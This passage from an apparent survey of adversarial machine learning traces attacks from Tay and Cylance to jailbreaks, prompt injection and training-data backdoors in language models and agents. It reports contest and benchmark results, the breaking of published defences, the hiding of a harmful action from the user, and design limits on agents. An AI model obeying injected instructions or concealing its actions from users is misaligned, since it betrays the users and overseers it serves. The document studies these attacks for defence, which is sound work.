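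These surveys record what people said, but Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study of products, which found that 41% of mobile apps containing machine learning models did nothing to protect them. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) builds on the early interviews by Kumar and colleagues with a new round, designed to test whether people's concern depends on their background and whether time, money and ethics affect which protections companies adopt.

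### Tay and Cylance

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was meant to learn from conversations. Users soon got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The messages were public and Microsoft apologised for them, so there is no doubt about what happened, but the cause is less certain. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a weakness it did not describe, and people usually cite Tay as a case of poisoning. But some of the messages appeared because users had told Tay to repeat their words, which does not require any change to the model.

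Kumar and colleagues suggest Tay as one reason why the companies they interviewed feared poisoning most. One financial company told them it worried about a similar attack on the products it recommended to customers.

The other case is from 2019, when the security company Skylight Cyber got malware past an antivirus program by Cylance that relied on machine learning. Its researchers took the program apart and discovered that it was biased in favour of a popular computer game. They added text from the game's files to the end of malicious files, which still worked. Cylance's program then accepted all ten malware programs that the researchers had picked as the most common that May, and most of a larger sample. This was a good word attack like those on spam filters 15 years earlier, and it did not require gradients either. Skylight Cyber published its method and Cylance acknowledged the problem,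 so the weakness is well attested, but the researchers' demonstration does not show that criminals used the method.

### Why so few attacks were visible

In 2020 the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. The incidents and surveys from 2022 give no sign that the share came close to 30%.

One possible reason is that the risk was low. Many companies trained their models on data that outsiders could not reach, or used them for tasks where nobody would gain from a mistake. The questionnaire answers fit this explanation, but most respondents knew little about the attacks.

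Companies may also have missed attacks. Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers could not detect or respond to attacks on machine learning. Even people who noticed a failure could not always tell whether someone had caused it, as with the autonomous vehicles. A successful evasion attack may go unnoticed because the system records the input as harmless. The small number of reports is therefore a lower limit on the number of attacks.

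The best-supported explanation is that attackers had easier ways in. The phishing pages are direct evidence of this, since their makers were attacking a system built on deep networks and often needed only a blurred logo. The pages also show that evasion was not rare, although the kind that researchers studied most seems to have been. This supports the version of the claim in which security lagged because research concentrated on unrealistic attacks, at least for image classifiers and malware detectors before about 2023.

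That explanation depends on how much effort each kind of attack takes, which can change. If companies block the simple tricks, or if software makes sophisticated attacks easy to run, attackers have more reason to use the sophisticated ones. Language models also changed the situation, because anyone who can write a sentence can try to attack one.

### Catalogues, guidance and law

Kumar and colleagues had asked for a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning, modelled on ATT&CK, a list of hackers' techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains and many security teams use. Later in 2020 MITRE, Microsoft and other organisations published a first version, which became MITRE ATLAS. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as gaining access or evading a model, and illustrates them with case studies that include Tay and Cylance. The case studies include researchers'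 exercises as well as real incidents, so their number is a poor measure of how common attacks are.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, updated in 2025, gives companies common terms for attacks and describes possible defences. Its use is voluntary. It calls many of the defences limited and empirical, and warns that a system optimised only for accuracy tends to be less robust, so organisations may have to decide which properties matter most to them.

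The European Union went further by making robustness a legal duty. Article 15 of its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not specify a minimum robust accuracy or a perturbation budget. Providers therefore have to judge which attacks are realistic for their systems, the question Gilmer and colleagues had accused researchers of neglecting.

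The duty was due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed it through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to a National Law Review article from that month, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

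## Language models and agents, 2023 to 2026

After chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022, it became harder to know which attacks to expect. A chatbot runs on a language model, a deep network that continues a text one token at a time. Attacks on image classifiers usually aim for a wrong label and keep the change to the input within a limit ε, but these rules do not fit a language model.

A photo of a cat has one correct label, but a request for a letter of complaint has many good answers, and people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts. Adding "not" to a sentence changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. When the attacker is the user, there is no original text to stay close to, because the attacker writes the whole message.

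A language model also receives its instructions and its data in a single stream of text. The stream might contain the developer's rules, then the user's question, then a web page the model has looked up. Special markers show where each part begins, but the markers are also tokens in the stream. The model has learned from examples to treat the parts differently, and nothing else enforces the difference. Ordinary software usually keeps instructions and data apart, so a browser can display the sentence "delete all files" without treating it as a command.

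### How prompt injection works

A prompt injection is an instruction placed in material that a model reads while doing a task for a user. Suppose someone asks an assistant to list the ingredients for a soup from a recipe website, and the page also contains a request, in white letters on a white background, that AI assistants praise the author's cookbook. The user can't see the request, but the model receives it as a sentence like any other. If the assistant lists the ingredients and then recommends the cookbook, it has followed an instruction that did not come from the user.

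Users often want the model to follow some of the instructions on a web page, so training it to ignore them all would not solve the problem. Someone who asks for help cooking a soup, for example, wants the model to follow the recipe. The model has to work out which instructions serve the user, and like any classifier, it can get this wrong on inputs unlike those in its training data.

The damage can be greater with an agent, a language model that can use tools, for example to send email, edit files or buy things. A malicious page can then make the model take actions as well as produce text, an attack NIST calls agent hijacking. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to make the model do something its developer trained it to refuse. A company can close the account of a user who keeps attempting jailbreaks, but a user whose agent reads a malicious page has done nothing wrong.

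### Early attacks on text

The first systematic attacks on chatbots used a method that had worked on images, an automated search for the most damaging input. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested two existing search methods on Vicuna, an open chatbot trained to avoid toxic answers. By adding up to 30 tokens to a conversation, the better method produced toxic output in only 6% to 8% of cases.

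Either Vicuna was robust or the searches were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues tested the searches on problems with known solutions. They tried huge numbers of token sequences on GPT-2, a small older model, until they found some that made it produce a particular rare word. They then tested whether the search methods could find such a sequence. The better method solved 11.1% of the problems, and only 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. The searches were therefore too weak to show whether any model was robust.

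The attack worked every time on all four of the tested chatbots that accept pictures as well as text. Pixel values can change gradually, so a search can follow the gradient. In text, the gradient may point from "cat" towards something between "cat" and "dog", where there is no word.

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would also succeed with text alone, and they were soon proved right. Later in 2023, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, professors at Carnegie Mellon University, found that they could jailbreak models by adding random-looking characters to a request, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. The two also founded Gray Swan, which now tests models for most of the leading developers.

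### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

The most pessimistic assessment of this research on large language models (LLMs) is *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), first posted in February 2025. Researchers spent a decade on a simplified problem, small changes to images, and still have not solved it. Rando and colleagues argue that the problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their six case studies include jailbreaks, which are harder in all three ways.

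A jailbreak succeeds if the answer is harmful, but nobody has a formal definition of "harmful". Early studies searched the answers for certain phrases, and later ones asked another language model to judge them. Non-experts also struggle to judge answers, because they can't tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic. According to SecurityWeek, the company replied that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already public. Whether an answer with only such information counts as a successful attack depends on how "harmful" is defined.

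Designers need strong attacks to train and test against. With images, a computer can find them by raising the model's loss. With language models, no loss measures harm, so researchers optimise a substitute, such as the probability that the answer begins with an agreement to help. The possible inputs are practically unlimited, and the best attacks often come from people. Certified defences don't carry over either, because they guarantee that the answer stays the same only if the input changes by no more than a stated amount, and there is no natural limit to set for prompts.

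Evaluation is also difficult. Many judge models count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, the two will tend to miss the same harmful answers, and the defence will look better than it is. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score, so testers also have to measure usefulness, which no single test does. Companies also change their models without notice, which can make experiments impossible to repeat.

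The number of messages an attacker may send can matter as much as the choice of model. Researchers at the technology company Cisco compared single harmful requests with conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals. The table gives some of the attackers' success rates from SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. (The article calls the attacks prompt injection, but the attacker is the user, so they are jailbreaks in the sense used here.)

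| Model | Single requests | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning (xAI) | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 looks slightly safer than Claude Opus 4.6 in the first test but clearly less safe in the second. Turning on reasoning mode cut Grok's rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%.

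Rando and colleagues' argument fits jailbreaks better than prompt injections. As they acknowledge, a prompt injection often has a clear goal, so a tester can check whether it worked, for example by seeing whether the agent sent a forbidden email. But strong prompt injections are still hard to find, and experiments with them are still hard to repeat.

### Evidence that attacks now cost more

Some attacks now cost much more, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that there has been no progress. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, a July 2026 press release from the non-profit FAR.AI, reports the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI defines this as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biological weapons. It combined more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading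 models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI had found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending the equivalent of $14,200.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that worst-case robustness has barely improved. The FAR.AI results don't contradict this, because the tests used known techniques, and a new technique might work on all four models. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards, but warns that meeting it does not make a model secure.

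Still, real attackers often use the easiest method that works, as the phishing pages showed, so making a model harder to attack protects it even without guaranteeing its security. This protects one company's model better than it protects the public, however, because an attacker can switch to an easier target. The word "any" in the paper's subtitle is therefore too strong, at least for the best-defended models.

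### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, several of them known for breaking image defences, did the same to language model defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of these defences, but the designers had typically tested them with a fixed collection of old attacks, or with a general search that took no account of the defence. Adaptive tests had become standard for image defences by 2020, but Nasr and colleagues consider the testing of language model defences worse than that of image defences a decade earlier.

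They used four kinds of adaptive attack: following gradients, training a language model to write better attacks, repeatedly varying texts and selecting the most successful, and holding a contest with more than 500 human participants. The table shows the results of the automated attacks on some of the defences.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | over 95% |
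| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known jailbreaks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against known prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate model looks for attacks | over 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model looks for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

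The fixed attacks of a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1% against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The rates in the table are not comparable with one another because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defence's original test. They also gave the attacker a lot of computing power, so the figures do not show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. They still recommend detectors as one layer of protection, since these can stop unsophisticated attacks.

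On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. With images, automated attacks had done better than people. Automated attacks on text also took a lot of computation. One well-known method uses 256,000 queries, in 500 steps of 512 each, to find a string of 20 tokens.

The designers were working on the right problem, so it is hard to blame these failures on a lack of interest in security. They could also have read about adaptive attacks in papers that were already several years old.

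### Public contests

Developers and governments now sponsor attack contests open to anyone, because people find attacks that programs miss. Gray Swan ran one with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025, in which participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break rules in 44 specified ways (Gray Swan, 2025). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and that more than 62,000 of those attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded.

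Instructions hidden in outside material worked much better than direct requests. They breached confidentiality in 29.8% of attempts, compared with 7.8% for direct requests. When the organisers reused a selection of the attacks, a single attempt produced 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced close to 100% for most models.

A second contest, late in 2025, dealt only with prompt injection and added the condition that the agent's final answer to the user must not reveal the harmful action it had taken. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios, and against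 Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.

The 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on other models. None of the selected attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a weaker open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. General ability predicted robustness poorly. The correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and its attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Dziemian and colleagues think the way developers train a model matters more.

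The participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action to cause, while real attackers usually have neither advantage. But attackers get many chances against an agent that reads thousands of emails and pages a day, so even a 0.5% success rate is a risk. The contest has since become a regular event, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several more rounds in 2026.

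### One success in many attempts

A defence that stops 99% of attempts sounds strong, but an attacker can often try again. If attempts are independent, the chance that all of 100 attempts fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At least one succeeds with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

For a defence that stops 99.5%, the figure is still 39%.

Real attack attempts are rarely independent. For example, a defence could stop every attack in 99 of 100 scenarios and none in the last one. It would stop 99% of attempts spread evenly over the scenarios, but an attacker who kept trying in one of the 99 protected scenarios would never succeed.

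Repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 show a milder form of this. Anthropic published the results in February 2026 in the model's system card, a developer's report on tests of a new model. When the model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, a single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time, VentureBeat reports. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If attempts were independent, the rate without safeguards would have reached 86% after only ten. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

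An attacker who learns from failures can also do better than the calculation suggests. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successful attacks on every model grew roughly in line with attempts, so participants did not seem to be running out of attacks that worked.

### The newest figures

By July 2026 Anthropic was reporting much lower success rates. On a Gray Swan benchmark, prompt injections succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8, released two months earlier, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The benchmark is a fixed collection of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios (The Space Lab, *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks*, 2026), the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues found misleading.

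In a separate test with a web browser, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without extra protection. None succeeded in 129 scenarios when Anthropic added one program that looks for hidden instructions and another that blocks dangerous actions. The 129 scenarios are not a random sample of real attacks, but even if they were, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% (at 95% confidence). Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded less often than attacks on Claude Opus 5 in the browser test without protection (0.93%), but more often on the Gray Swan benchmark (5.9%). Figures from different companies are even harder to compare because, as VentureBeat points out, each developer chooses its own tests.

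In December 2026 Gray Swan launched a public tracker that tests models from many developers in the same way. Attackers succeeded least often against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, compromising them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's models were close behind. Open models, which anyone can download, did far worse. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells testing to several of the companies it ranks, and Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so the tracker is independent only in a limited sense.

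Other tests give less comforting results:

- *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of instructions hidden in technical documents, found an average success rate of 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 55.8% for the older GPT-4o and more than 83% for three small open models. For four kinds of attack, the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 was between 0% and 5%, so other kinds must have worked much more often.
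- Cohen and Segal (2026), in *ENT-IPI Bench*, tested eight leading models as office agents and report that each failed in most of 147 scenarios. Their company sells AI security products, which gives it a reason to choose difficult scenarios.
- *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used groups of language models as adaptive attackers. More capable models worked together better at this, and the paper concludes that leading models might remain vulnerable as attackers improve too.

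The best models are clearly harder to hijack than those of 2025, at least with known attacks. Their resistance to a determined adaptive attacker is much less certain, and OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Poisoned training data

None of these tests would reliably find a backdoor, because the testers don't know the trigger. Developers train language models on text from across the internet, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would be impractical for a very large collection.

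Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly the same as models and training sets grew. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The largest training set was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share of it that an attacker needed to poison was only about a forty-third as large. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training on selected examples that follows.

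The largest of these models is still small compared with the leading models, and Rando and colleagues note that later stages of training can overwrite a backdoor. But fine-tuning may also introduce one. In July 2026 the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported, in *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей*, that Katie Paxton-Fear and colleagues had used fewer than ten malicious examples to make a model write insecure code, while it otherwise seemed to work normally.

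### Restricting what an agent can do

Some designers assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model, and limit what the agent can do when that happens. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* explains that the security company Zenity distinguishes soft boundaries, such as training and filters, from hard ones, which make an action technically impossible. Soft boundaries can only make a harmful action less likely.

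A common rule for where to put hard boundaries is based on the "lethal trifecta", which Vedomosti also describes. An agent may leak secrets if it has access to private data, reads untrusted material and can send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of leak. For example, an assistant that reads recipe pages but has no access to private data can still give a bad answer, but it can't leak secrets.

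A designer can also have the software fix an agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to Anna, the software can restrict the agent at the start to sending one email, to Anna. Text on the page may still spoil the summary, but it can't change the recipient or add a second email. Dziemian and colleagues call for such designs, which keep untrusted text from controlling the agent's actions. Like a certified defence, such a design can protect against attacks nobody has thought of, but only within the limits the designer has set.

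Hard boundaries make agents less useful. An agent that must fix its plan before reading an email can't carry out a list of tasks in that email. Zenity says companies often relax hard boundaries under competitive pressure. The software that enforces the boundaries can also have flaws. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes weaknesses in coding agents from three leading developers, where steps that were each safe alone could together expose secrets.

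Restrictions on agents have improved the prospects for limiting the damage from prompt injection more than for preventing it. They turn part of the problem into ordinary software security, where engineers can state what an agent must never do and check whether the program allows it. There is little public evidence yet on how well complete, restricted agents withstand adaptive attackers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a three-week contest with large prizes that targets agents as companies deploy them, including the software around the model.

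## How much was published, and what researchers were rewarded for

Research on jailbreaks and prompt injection added to an already very large literature. Nicholas Carlini, who helped break many of the defences described earlier, kept the best-known count. He listed papers on adversarial examples on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, often before peer review. His reading guide (Carlini, 2018), last updated in November 2019, put the list at more than 1,000 papers. The list had 13,697 when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. It grew by an average of roughly 2,200 papers a year between those dates.

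Researchers at Waseda University have continued the list with a classifier trained on Carlini's entries, which scores each new arXiv paper by its words. From 15 September 2025 to 1 September 2026 it selected 2,806 papers, or about 240 a month. That is above the average for Carlini's list, but his list was probably also growing faster than its average by 2025, so the two figures don't show whether the field is still speeding up.

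In a test on papers it had not seen, the classifier scored a paper from Carlini's list higher than an unrelated paper 99.8% of the time. But the Waseda list includes every paper with a score of at least 40%, and most new papers on arXiv have nothing to do with the subject, so even rare mistakes add up. The entries for August 2026 include a paper on using machine learning to detect SQL injection, an attack on ordinary databases, and one on recognising machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. They also include many papers on backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injection, so the list now covers much more than adversarial examples narrowly defined.

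### Why the totals differ

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts articles on adversarial machine learning as a whole, using many databases rather than one website. The table shows its figures for English-language articles from 2019 to 2024.

| Country | Share of world total | Articles | Citations per article | Change, 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 27% | 8,984 | 25.9 | +105% |
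| United States | 18% | 6,064 | 43.3 | −9% |
| India | 12% | 3,848 | 11.7 | +395% |
| United Kingdom | 4% | 1,405 | 35.0 | +23% |
| Germany | 3% | 905 | 30.6 | −13% |

If China's 8,984 articles are 27% of the total, researchers worldwide published about 33,000 articles in those six years. That is more than twice as many as Carlini's list contains, even though the list covers a longer period.

The difference comes partly from the many journal articles that never appear on arXiv and partly from ETO's broader topic. ETO's count also depends on how it selects articles. Its *Documentation* describes the numbers as estimates, because statistical models assign articles to topics and experts can disagree about where a topic ends. ETO also leaves out articles without an English title or abstract, which probably affects China's count most. An article with authors in two countries counts once for each,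 so adding up the country counts would overstate the total.

Even counts made at about the same time can differ a good deal. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues reported in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) that more than 3,000 papers had appeared on arXiv since their first survey, which covered work up to the start of 2018. The research firm Adversa found nearly 2,000 papers in one repository over a whole decade, according to Dark Reading's *Expect an Increase in Attacks on AI Systems*.

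Yearly figures are easier to find for narrower topics. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) counts publications on automated red teaming, the use of software to attack a system to find its weaknesses. There were 376 in 2022, 569 in 2023, 2,043 in 2024 and 1,352 in 2025. The search terms range from "evasion attacks" to "profanity", so some of these papers are loosely related to security. Publications may have fallen in 2025, or databases may not yet have indexed all of that year's papers.

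### The share of AI research

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that publication sped up after 2015 in all five AI subfields it examined, so a growing number of security papers does not show that security received more attention relative to other work.

ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine between 2019 and 2024, or roughly 10% of all English-language AI research. This suggests a total of about 2 million articles, of which adversarial machine learning makes up about 1.7%.

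A 1.7% share is small compared with that of large language models. ETO counts more than 130,000 articles on them over the same years, about four times as many as on adversarial machine learning. But it counts only about 23,000 on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles and systems of cooperating machines, and which most people would consider a major part of AI.

Research on adversarial machine learning grew more slowly than research on autonomy in the two leading countries, China and the United States. Chinese output rose by 105% on adversarial machine learning and 268% on autonomy. American output fell by 9% on adversarial machine learning and rose by 28% on autonomy. This gives some support to the claim that security research lagged behind research on making systems more capable, at least in these countries after 2019. But some American researchers may have moved to the security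 of language models and published work that ETO's models assign to another topic. Research on language models grew by 886% in those years.

None of this applies to the years just after 2013. Carlini's list had only a little over 1,000 papers in 2019, so there were few papers on attacking deep networks when such networks first came into wide use. In a later account of the 2016 paper that broke defensive distillation, Carlini recalled that earlier papers often did not compare their methods with previous ones, partly because there weren't many. A year before writing that paper, he and Wagner were security researchers who knew little about machine learning.

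### Attack papers and defence papers

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, examined how researchers divided their work between attacks and defences. Zhang started with 16 "systematisation of knowledge" papers, which organise existing security research on a topic, and labelled each paper they cited by its main contribution. The analysis excluded surveys, benchmarks and papers with no dominant contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

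The ratio differed widely between conferences.

| Conference | Field | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | Security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | Security | 1.95 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |
| AAAI | AI in general | 0.71 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
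| ICCV | Computer vision | 10.00 |
| ECCV | Computer vision | 17.00 |

Security venues together published 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defence papers, a ratio of 2.10 to 1. AI venues, including those in computer vision, published 332 and 297, or 1.12 to 1. The ratios of 10 and 17 are whole numbers, so the counts behind them are probably small, perhaps 17 papers against one.

A count that did not depend on citations gives a similar result for security conferences. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues found at the same four conferences, 24 were about defences. If the other 64 were about attacks, there were about 2.7 attack papers for every defence paper.

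In Zhang's data, attack and defence papers were both rare until about 2015 and rose together. From about 2016, attack papers outnumbered defence papers every year, with the largest gap in 2021. The gap seems to narrow after 2022, but both counts also fall, which Zhang attributes to the method. It takes years to write and publish a paper that organises a topic, so recent work is missing from the bibliographies.

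### How fragile the ratio is

Zhang acknowledges that the sample, built from the bibliographies of 16 papers, reflects what those papers cite. Two of them have a large influence on the result. One, on how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. The other, on certified defences, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers.

Across all 16 of Zhang's bibliographies, counting duplicates, the ratio of attack papers to defence papers is 1.40. Without the bibliography from the paper on black-box attacks it would be 1.10, and without the one from the paper on certified defences it would be 1.92, so the overall ratio depends heavily on which topics the 16 papers happen to cover. Stronger evidence is that attack papers outnumber defence papers in 12 of the 16 bibliographies listed (Zhang reports 11 in the text). The exceptions mostly concern defensive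 methods, such as certified defences and filters against jailbreaks.

Zhang also looked at a second set of surveys, on subjects such as deepfakes, speech recognition and language models, and reports an average of 2.15 attack papers per defence paper. This number exaggerates the imbalance because it is an average of ratios. If one survey cites four attack papers for every defence paper and another cites four defence papers for every attack paper, the average is

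(4 + 1/4) / 2 = 2.125

although the two surveys balance. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys behind Zhang's average gives 627 on attacks and 374 on defences, or 1.68 to 1. That is still a clear majority for attacks, though papers cited by several surveys count more than once.

The labels also involve judgment. Zhang classes methods for evading face recognition as attacks because they defeat a learning system, but people who use them to avoid surveillance might call them defences. One of the 16 papers covers these methods, and it contributed 48 attack papers and 13 defence papers before duplicates were removed.

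The number of papers is also a poor measure of effort. If a defence paper took twice as much work as an attack paper, the 518 defence papers would represent as much work as 1,036 attack papers, and researchers in Zhang's sample would have put more effort into defence than into attack. The factor of two is hypothetical, but Zhang attributes the imbalance partly to defence taking more work.

### Why attacks may be easier to publish

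Zhang proposes novelty as one of the reasons. Researchers can publish a new attack, a known attack on a new target, or evidence that a system fails in a situation nobody had tested. Each new language model or way of using one provides another target. Zhang cites a surge of papers on membership inference after the release of the GPT models. Membership inference is the attempt to find out whether a text was in a model's training data. Many of those papers had weak tests.

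Attack papers also have to prove less than defence papers. They can show a failure in one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and attacks without making the system much slower or less accurate. Zhang gives an example from federated learning, where many devices train a shared model by sending in gradients instead of their data. An attacker can try to reconstruct the data from a gradient, and the strongest published results are often for gradients calculated from a single training example, but a defence has to work in more realistic cases too. A defence against one kind of attack can even make another kind easier.

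A new attack can also break a published defence and leave little of the original result, whereas an attack paper can keep its reputation after companies have fixed the weakness. Carlini writes that he alone has broken more than 30 published defences and about a dozen unpublished ones, so anyone who proposes a defence faces this risk.

Cost may also matter. Researchers can use fairly ordinary laboratory equipment to extract a network by measuring a chip's physical signals, such as its power use. Preventing this may require a redesigned chip, which a university group can't produce and install in people's devices.

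ETO's data on companies is consistent with Zhang's last explanation, that companies have defences they don't publish. Microsoft published more articles on adversarial machine learning between 2019 and 2024 than any other company, but only 140, compared with 545 for the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The ten most productive companies together published at most 836, about 2.5% of the world total. ETO's *Key trends in global cybersecurity research* notes that companies such as Google and Microsoft may keep much of their security research private for security or competitive reasons. But the low numbers are equally consistent with companies doing little work on the subject, and the interviews at 28 organisations in 2020 suggest that many were doing little.

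The conference figures fit an explanation based on incentives, since the ratio changes with the venue even though the subject is the same, but they can't confirm it. Security conferences might reject defence papers more often, or they might receive fewer because people who build defences prefer machine learning conferences. Researchers would need data on rejected papers to distinguish these possibilities.

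Subtracting the papers in security and AI venues from Zhang's totals leaves 123 attack papers and 131 defence papers, which are preprints or appeared in other venues. The slight majority of defences weakly supports the idea that defence papers have a harder time getting into leading conferences, since rejected papers might well end up in this group. But a difference of eight papers could easily be chance.

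### Why weak defences were published

In Zhang's sample, the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS published slightly more defence papers than attack papers, so they evidently did reward work on defences. But most of the image defences that researchers found to fail under better attacks also came from these conferences.

The person who designs a defence usually also chooses and runs the attacks on it. A stronger attack can only lower the robust accuracy in the paper, and designing one takes time and skill, so a designer who stops testing early reports better results. Reviewers rarely have time to design their own attacks, so the defence often fails only after publication, when another team publishes a paper about breaking it. Both teams then have a publication, but users are no better protected than before.

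This can happen without dishonesty. Designers want their defence to work, so they may take a failed attack as good news. Some seem to have done so when they reported nearly 40% accuracy against an attacker that could turn every image grey.

Incentives can't be the whole explanation, because Tramèr and colleagues also got past defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks. Those designers had risked disproving their own results. They seem to have lacked the skill to attack their own work well, which would be understandable in a field where few people had done it for long. Rewarding defence papers more, without also rewarding careful tests, might have produced more weak defences.

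### Objections to a shift towards defence

Zhang considers the objection that attack research should come first. Researchers need to know how systems fail before they can protect them, and a defence built too early may protect against the wrong threat. Attack research can also show that a threat is smaller than people thought, as one of the papers on reconstructing data from gradients did.

Zhang replies that researchers have already spent years studying some areas, including adversarial examples and model extraction, where another attack may now be less useful than a better defence. The imbalance also grew from 2017 to 2022 in Zhang's data, when it should have shrunk as the field matured if it belonged to an early stage.

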